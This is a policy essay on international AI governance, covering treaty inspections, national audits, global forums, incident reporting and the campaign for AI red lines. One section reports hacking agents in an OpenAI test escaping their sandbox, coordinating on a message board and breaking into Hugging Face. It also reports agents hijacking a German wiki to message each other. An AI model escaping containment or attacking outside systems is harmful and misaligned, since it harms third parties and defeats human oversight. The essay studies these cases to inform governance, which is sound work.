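Trade is the most tested incentive. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may not sell some of the chemicals it controls to states outside it, which gives a country with a chemical industry a good reason to join. The IAEA and OPCW also help members with peaceful uses of nuclear energy and chemistry. Access to advanced chips could be a stronger incentive for most countries, which cannot make their own. Chip access would influence China less each year as Chinese chips improve, and it gives the United States, where the main chip designers are based, no reason to open its own sites to inspectors.

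The United States and China would have to value what they learned about each other. New START allowed the United States and Russia up to 18 inspections each a year, and equal numbers were fair because their arsenals were similar in size. The largest known American clusters have five times the computing power of the Chinese ones, so with 18 visits each, Chinese inspectors would have much more to cover. If the two countries instead shared 36 visits in proportion to their computing power, 30 would be to American sites. The United States might call that unfair, although any given chip would have about the same chance of being inspected in either country.

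Equal inspection rights also have to work in practice. When Russia stopped inspections in 2022, it complained that Western restrictions on flights and visas kept its own inspectors out of the United States. Whatever Russia's real motive, an AI treaty should settle visas and travel in advance so that nobody can use them as an excuse to refuse inspections.

States also worry about how inspectors might use what they learn. The United States rejected a plan for inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention partly because they might expose companies' secrets. After Washington offered up to $20 million for information about Iran's programme, Iran told the IAEA that nobody must disclose or misuse such information. American newspapers had already reported in 1999 that US intelligence had used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on the government.

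Under the chemical weapons treaty, a host can cover equipment, remove papers and log off computers before inspectors enter. Logging off the computers in a data centre would defeat the purpose of the visit. Brazil and the IAEA reached a more useful compromise in 2004, when Brazil hid its uranium centrifuges behind screens and the IAEA agreed to verify the uranium going in and out. Power meters and network recorders could allow similar indirect checks on AI, but they still need to pass trials.

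Iran's experience raises a less familiar concern, which is that attackers could use a list of declared sites to choose targets. India and Pakistan have partly addressed this risk. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they exchange lists of the installations' locations every January. An AI treaty could similarly protect only declared data centres, which would give states a reason to declare theirs. The promise would be only as reliable as the governments making it, but there would be no downside to including it.

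### Joining national audits together

If states will not admit an international inspectorate, perhaps each could audit its own developers and accept the others' results. The EU has legal powers, the American companies are hiring auditors, and China could set up its own scheme. This could start soon and would keep most secrets within each country. Aviation regulators do roughly the same when they rely, as they normally do, on the authority that first certified an aircraft.

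That trust broke down in March 2019, after a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed. China grounded the aircraft two days before the American regulator did, and Europe's regulator insisted on its own review before letting it fly again. Nobody suspected the US government of wanting unsafe aircraft. But under a cap on training, the home government might itself be cheating, so foreign states would have much more reason to doubt its auditors.

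The evidence would also be hard to share. The Commission's regulation protects business secrets, and the Commission's outside experts must keep what they learn confidential. The American process for designating covered models is classified. China would therefore receive conclusions from the EU and the United States without the records behind them, and would probably share no more in return.

The United States and China have had a similar dispute over inspections in finance. For more than a decade, China kept American inspectors from examining the auditors of Chinese companies listed in New York. In 2020 Congress threatened to ban trading in those companies' shares. The two governments reached an agreement in August 2022, and American inspectors then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong, where they checked eight audits by two firms and found serious deficiencies in seven.

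This episode supports the objection, since the home auditors' work was often poor. But it also suggests a way around it, because China let foreigners check the auditors once refusing carried heavy penalties. AI weights are more sensitive than company accounts, and neither country could threaten the other quite so easily. Still, checking a sample of national audits would require far fewer foreign visits than auditing every site.

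The sample cannot be too small. Suppose a country's auditors approve 50 sites and cover up breaches at three of them. If foreign inspectors choose 10 sites at random and repeat the audits properly, they have about a 50% chance of picking at least one of the three. With 25 sites, the chance rises to 88%. The inspectors would have to choose the sites themselves, and the host would have to let them in at short notice.

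Joint teams could also carry out inspections. Since 1991 Brazil and Argentina, former nuclear rivals, have run a common agency that sends each country's inspectors to the other's plants. The IAEA works alongside it but can draw its own conclusions. Chinese and American auditors could begin with one volunteered data centre in each country. These centres would run open-weight models, so neither side would have to reveal secrets.

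## Whether universal forums or selective summits coordinate safety better

Governments can warn each other about a dangerous incident, or agree on what no AI should be allowed to do, without letting inspectors into a data centre. Several forums already do some of this, but they differ in who takes part, how long they last and what role companies have.

| | UN Dialogue and Panel | Summits and institute network | OECD and G7 | WAICO | US–China channel |
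|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | General Assembly resolution | Host's invitation; mission statement for the network | Treaty for the OECD; none for the G7 | Treaty | Matching government statements |
| Members | All 193 UN members | About 90 signatories in New Delhi; ten in the network | Mostly wealthy democracies | At least 37 signatories | Two |
| Continuity | One more Dialogue scheduled; Panel serves until 2029 | New host each time; Britain coordinates the network | Permanent OECD staff; new G7 presidency every year | Headquarters in Shanghai | Regular dialogue planned; no staff named |
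| Company role | Speak at the Dialogue, donate, may have employees on the Panel | Make promises; give institutes access to models | Answer a voluntary questionnaire | None announced | None announced |
| Safety output | Yearly report on the evidence | Company safety frameworks; joint tests | Company reports; definitions of incidents and hazards | None announced at its founding | A route for warnings |
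| Highest power held | Assess evidence | Set standards (voluntary) | Receive reports (voluntary) | Convene | Receive reports (voluntary) |

The selective forums rank only slightly higher than the universal ones on the scale of six powers, because a company can ignore the OECD's questionnaire and either government can leave the incident channel unused. WAICO has a treaty but ranks no higher than forums without one, so the tasks members agree on seem to matter more than the legal form.

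### The break-in at Hugging Face

In mid-2026 OpenAI was testing how well AI agents could attack software. It had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that the agents exploited a previously unknown software flaw, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face. Some ran on a model OpenAI had not released. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, METR's investigators found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack.

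KQED reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion by itself, days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own tests. Hugging Face told the public on 16 July, and OpenAI identified itself as the source on 21 July.

American state law probably did not require OpenAI to report the break-in. California, New York and Illinois require developers to report "critical safety incidents", which they define in the same four categories. Three require actual harm, such as an injury. The fourth applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only outside a test designed to provoke this, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Arnold and Llerena doubted that the break-in met all these conditions. In August an official from California's emergency office told legislators that it "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI has since asked California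 for a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

The EU imposes a broader duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, although lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers internal testing. OpenAI told the AI Office about its incident, and *EU Engages OpenAI and Anthropic After AI Models Hacked Real Companies* quotes an unnamed Commission official as saying that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported their incidents before the public knew. If that is accurate, the system worked reasonably well in this case.

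It is less clear how well the reporting duty worked in another case. In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German wiki and used it to message each other. OpenAI filed a report with the European Commission, but a spokesperson would not say when, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI reported without undue delay, as required.

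The international forums had no comparable duty to rely on, and most were badly timed to respond:

- The Global Dialogue had ended nine days before Hugging Face's announcement and would not meet again for more than nine months. Incidents were not among the four areas of convergence that its co-chairs listed in September.
- The Scientific Panel could study the case in a thematic brief, but it has no right to see OpenAI's logs.
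- The next AI summit was almost a year away. The institute network does not appear to have made a public statement about the break-in.
- G7 leaders had discussed sharing information about incidents in June, according to Tanner and colleagues. The OECD's incident monitor draws on news reports, so it could not have warned anyone before journalists did.
- The first 29 countries signed WAICO's founding agreement on the day Hugging Face announced the break-in.
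- The United States and China did not agree on their incident channel until September.

It is unclear how far the break-in influenced that agreement. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cited the case as a reason for the two governments to keep talking. In November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said each government should be able to alert the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident, according to EconoTimes. The governments have not published a threshold for whether a similar break-in would be serious enough to warrant an alert.

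The break-in is weak evidence for either universal or selective forums, since neither had a procedure for handling it. The EU could demand answers because it had a law, but OpenAI decided how much most other people learned. The company let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. Mission Local reports that the researchers also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the incident.

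A forum could still help define what must be reported. If a duty to report applied only after serious harm, governments would hear about a similar break-in only once agents had hurt somebody. A reporting rule could instead use the OECD's definitions and cover hazards as well as incidents. OpenAI said that the industry has no established standard for disclosing such behaviour, according to PYMNTS, which cited Reuters.

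### The campaign for red lines

Red lines are uses or behaviours that governments would prohibit for every AI system. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, manage the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which they launched at the UN in September 2025. It asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, who now co-chair the UN's Scientific Panel. Z.ai, the Chinese company that made the Seoul commitments under the name Zhipu.ai, also signed.

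With less than four weeks left, governments are very unlikely to meet the deadline. The campaign's timetable was also less ambitious than its demand. The campaign hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse some initial red lines and that the Global Dialogue would define a set in Geneva. By the end of 2026, either the General Assembly would invite negotiations or a group of willing states would begin them. Even if every step had gone to plan, governments would only have agreed to negotiate and would not yet have had any rules to enforce.

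The campaign does not endorse a particular list, but it gives examples. Some concern uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or impersonating people. Others concern behaviour, such as an AI system copying itself without human permission. In six workshops over six months, participants kept arriving at the same six areas of danger:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control
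- cyberattacks
- autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- the safety of children

Participants chose to attend workshops on red lines, so their agreement is weak evidence of what governments would accept. It does suggest that a first list of red lines could be short.

Guterres used the term "red lines" differently in his opening speech to the Global Dialogue, which the UN published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*. His red lines were about human rights. He said AI must not strip people of dignity or entrench discrimination, and humans must make the important decisions in justice, healthcare and policing. He discussed frontier models separately, under safety, where he asked for common baselines and "common methods to evaluate and verify risks". A government could therefore support his red lines without accepting any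 limit on what a model can do.

Two days later, human rights groups held a session on red lines in Geneva. According to the Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026), participants said people still needed a shared understanding of what counts as a red line. They wanted to base the lines on international human rights law, and thought policymakers should act on harms researchers and campaigners had already documented instead of waiting for scientific consensus.

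The summits came closest to adopting red lines in Seoul in 2024, with the companies' promises and the ministers' plan for shared risk thresholds, but neither of the next two summits adopted any red lines. UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, has nearly universal membership and had already gone further in 2021, when its members adopted a nonbinding recommendation against using AI for social scoring or mass surveillance. The United States was not a member at the time. China supported the text, although human rights groups accuse its government of mass surveillance. The recommendation includes no test that would settle the accusation.

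### Why a red line needs a test

One of the campaign's examples would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of hacking agents capable of disrupting critical infrastructure. The break-in at Hugging Face shows how open this wording is to argument. OpenAI could say that it never released the agents, because they escaped from a test, and that a platform for sharing AI models is not critical infrastructure. A rival government could dispute both points, and an inspector could not settle the disagreement from the wording alone.

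Experts at talks in December 2025 looked for "measurable and enforceable" thresholds, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026). To test compliance with a ban on models that can copy themselves to another computer without permission, for example, evaluators would have to decide how well to protect the other computer, which tools to give the model and how many times to let it try. They would also need to set a maximum success rate, because no number of failed attempts proves that a model can never succeed.

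As with spot checks on model outputs, about 300 failed escape attempts in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the model succeeds less than 1% of the time, provided the attempts are independent and reflect the model's full ability. But a model that succeeded just under 1% of the time would still escape nearly 10,000 times in a million attempts. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would require about 30,000 consecutive failures. Scientists can tell governments how much testing each limit would require, but how many escapes to tolerate is a political choice.

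Verifying a ban on a use requires a different kind of evidence. Suppose a country accepts Guterres's rule that humans must decide in court cases. Inspectors would have to look at court records to see whether judges follow the rule, because testing the model would not show this. A judge who approved every recommendation within a minute would not really be deciding, so a measurable rule might require courts to publish how often judges overrule the system and how long they take. Journalists and lawyers could check some of this without access to model weights or data centres.

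Prohibitions without a test for compliance can still be useful, because they can shape national laws and make some conduct embarrassing. But one state cannot verify whether another is complying, which is what rivals would most want to know about prohibitions on dangerous capabilities.

### What universal membership adds

Developers could respond to a selective ban by moving to a country that has not joined. A universal forum can reach that country before it has a large data centre, when it has little to lose by joining. Once a data centre is bringing in jobs and tax revenue, the government will be more reluctant to accept restrictions.

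A single system is also much simpler for sending warnings. If every pair of the UN's 193 members had its own incident channel, they would need

193 × 192 / 2 = 18,528

channels. With a common hub, each state would need one contact point. The US-Chinese channel would still be quicker for those two governments, but most states have no prospect of a similar arrangement with either of them.

States also have to deal with competing groups. By the summer of 2026, Kazakhstan had signed the agreement founding WAICO, which is based in Shanghai, and joined Pax Silica, the American-led supply-chain group. Experts in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise worried that the two groups could further divide AI governance into two camps. If the groups defined an incident differently, Kazakhstan might have to report the same event twice under different rules. A universal forum could prevent that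 by setting common definitions.

Many governments want a universal forum to help them build capacity more than to coordinate safety. In the written consultations before the first Dialogue, governments ranked building capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Only governments will have to agree on the "common understandings" due in 2027, and the Center on International Cooperation sees a risk that they settle for the lowest common denominator. A text about schools and data centres could be useful but do nothing to prevent another break-in.

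### What selection adds

For work on tests, who takes part matters more than how many countries do. A few companies have the most capable models, and a few institutes have staff who know how to examine them. The institute network has already shown that its members can find the cause of conflicting results, which a two-day meeting of 163 delegations could hardly do.

Small groups can also keep difficult subjects separate. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes that US-Chinese talks remain a modest exchange of technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks and unreliable systems, with chip exports and open-source policy off the agenda. It also recommends that each delegation combine senior officials with technical experts, partly because talks in Geneva in 2024 stalled. This is a sensible way to start, but it would not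 produce a cap on training, and MacCarthy and Schonander do not want the talks to become arms control.

However, selective membership does not guarantee useful access. The American testing institute had an agreement with OpenAI to test models before release, but OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's internal tests. The institutes would need to see what companies do with unreleased models, and most institutes have no legal right to do so.

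Most states are also outside the institute network. It represents 35 states, counting every EU country, which leaves 158 UN members unrepresented. The UN advisory body's *Governing AI for Humanity* compared seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that they left out "whole parts of the world". The summits admit more states, but each new host can drop the previous host's work.

The red lines campaign suggests avoiding both problems by having a determined group of medium-sized states write a treaty without waiting for the great powers. It cites the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines, which the United States, Russia and China have not joined. This approach could work for bans on particular uses of AI, because each government can decide what to allow in its own market. It would do much less to limit dangerous training, which is concentrated in the United States and China.

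### Dividing the work

The speaker at the July discussion who wanted the UN to coordinate existing institutions compared its role to that of an orchestra conductor. Smaller groups would then do the technical work. Consistent with this, a speaker at the Global Dialogue asked for "minimum practical compatibility" in terms, risk categories, testing and incident reporting, while letting countries introduce rules at different speeds, according to a United Nations transcript. Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that participants in another session, at the New Delhi summit, proposed transparent incident reports and an international incident-response centre.

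Under such a system, if AI agents broke into a foreign company, their developer would first send its national authority a short notice, perhaps within a day. The authority would pass the notice to the response centre, which would warn the victim's country and any others at risk. The United States and China could use their own channel at the same time. The developer would send a fuller report once it had contained the agents. Institutes with secure access would study the logs, and the Scientific Panel would later tell every government what the institutes had learned.

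Arnold and Llerena recommend the same two steps, a simple notice followed by a full report, when writing the report would delay the response. This would also protect secrets, because the notice could go to many governments and the technical details to only a few. Arnold and Llerena point out that the EU's AI Act already allows the Commission to share confidential information with non-EU countries that have signed confidentiality agreements. However, some American state laws restrict what officials can pass on.

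The General Assembly could adopt a short list of red lines in plain language, which would give political support to tests based on it. To make the list specific enough to check, the institute network would write a test for each dangerous capability, and ISO and IEC could turn the tests into standards. National regulators would then apply the standards to companies.

A serious weakness of the proposal is that a coordinator cannot require a company to send the first notice, so each country would need its own law. Without such laws, the UN would have only the information companies chose to give it. The response centre would also need staff day and night, but under the resolution that created the UN's two AI bodies, the Secretary-General must use existing resources.

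States outside the testing groups might reasonably object to receiving conclusions from laboratories they cannot question. Participants at a July meeting in Geneva asked for a safety system that did not concentrate expertise and resources in the West, according to the Global Network Initiative. China, which is not in the institute network, might object for the same reason. The network could let outside states choose some of the tests and send observers, and a Chinese institute could repeat the tests on open-weight models.

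The UN is also about to change leaders, as Guterres is stepping down after ten years. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls building on his AI initiatives a key task for his successor. The next Secretary-General could give the UN's coordinating role more staff and attention, or let it weaken.

### What to look for in 2027

The second Global Dialogue takes place in New York on 3–4 May, and the next AI summit follows in Geneva on 21–22 June. With less than seven weeks between them, the summit could take up work agreed on in New York if officials prepared it beforehand.

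An agreement in New York on a definition of an AI incident that included near misses would be good evidence for universal forums. So would a list of national contact points or a request for the Panel to compare tests for red lines. If the text only repeated that AI has promise and that countries need more capacity, critics would have a better case that universal membership prevents agreement on anything specific.

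The case for summits would be stronger if companies in Geneva committed to reporting incidents that occur during internal tests, with a deadline and a named recipient, especially if both American and Chinese companies did so. Governments could also ask the institute network to publish a test for one red line by a certain date, and the next host could agree in advance to report on progress. Another declaration without names or dates would suggest that having developers at summits makes little difference.

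If the Geneva summit adopted and used New York's definition, that would be the best evidence that the two forums can divide the work. They could then run a drill in which one government sends a mock warning about an escaped agent and the organisers publish how many contact points reply within 24 hours.
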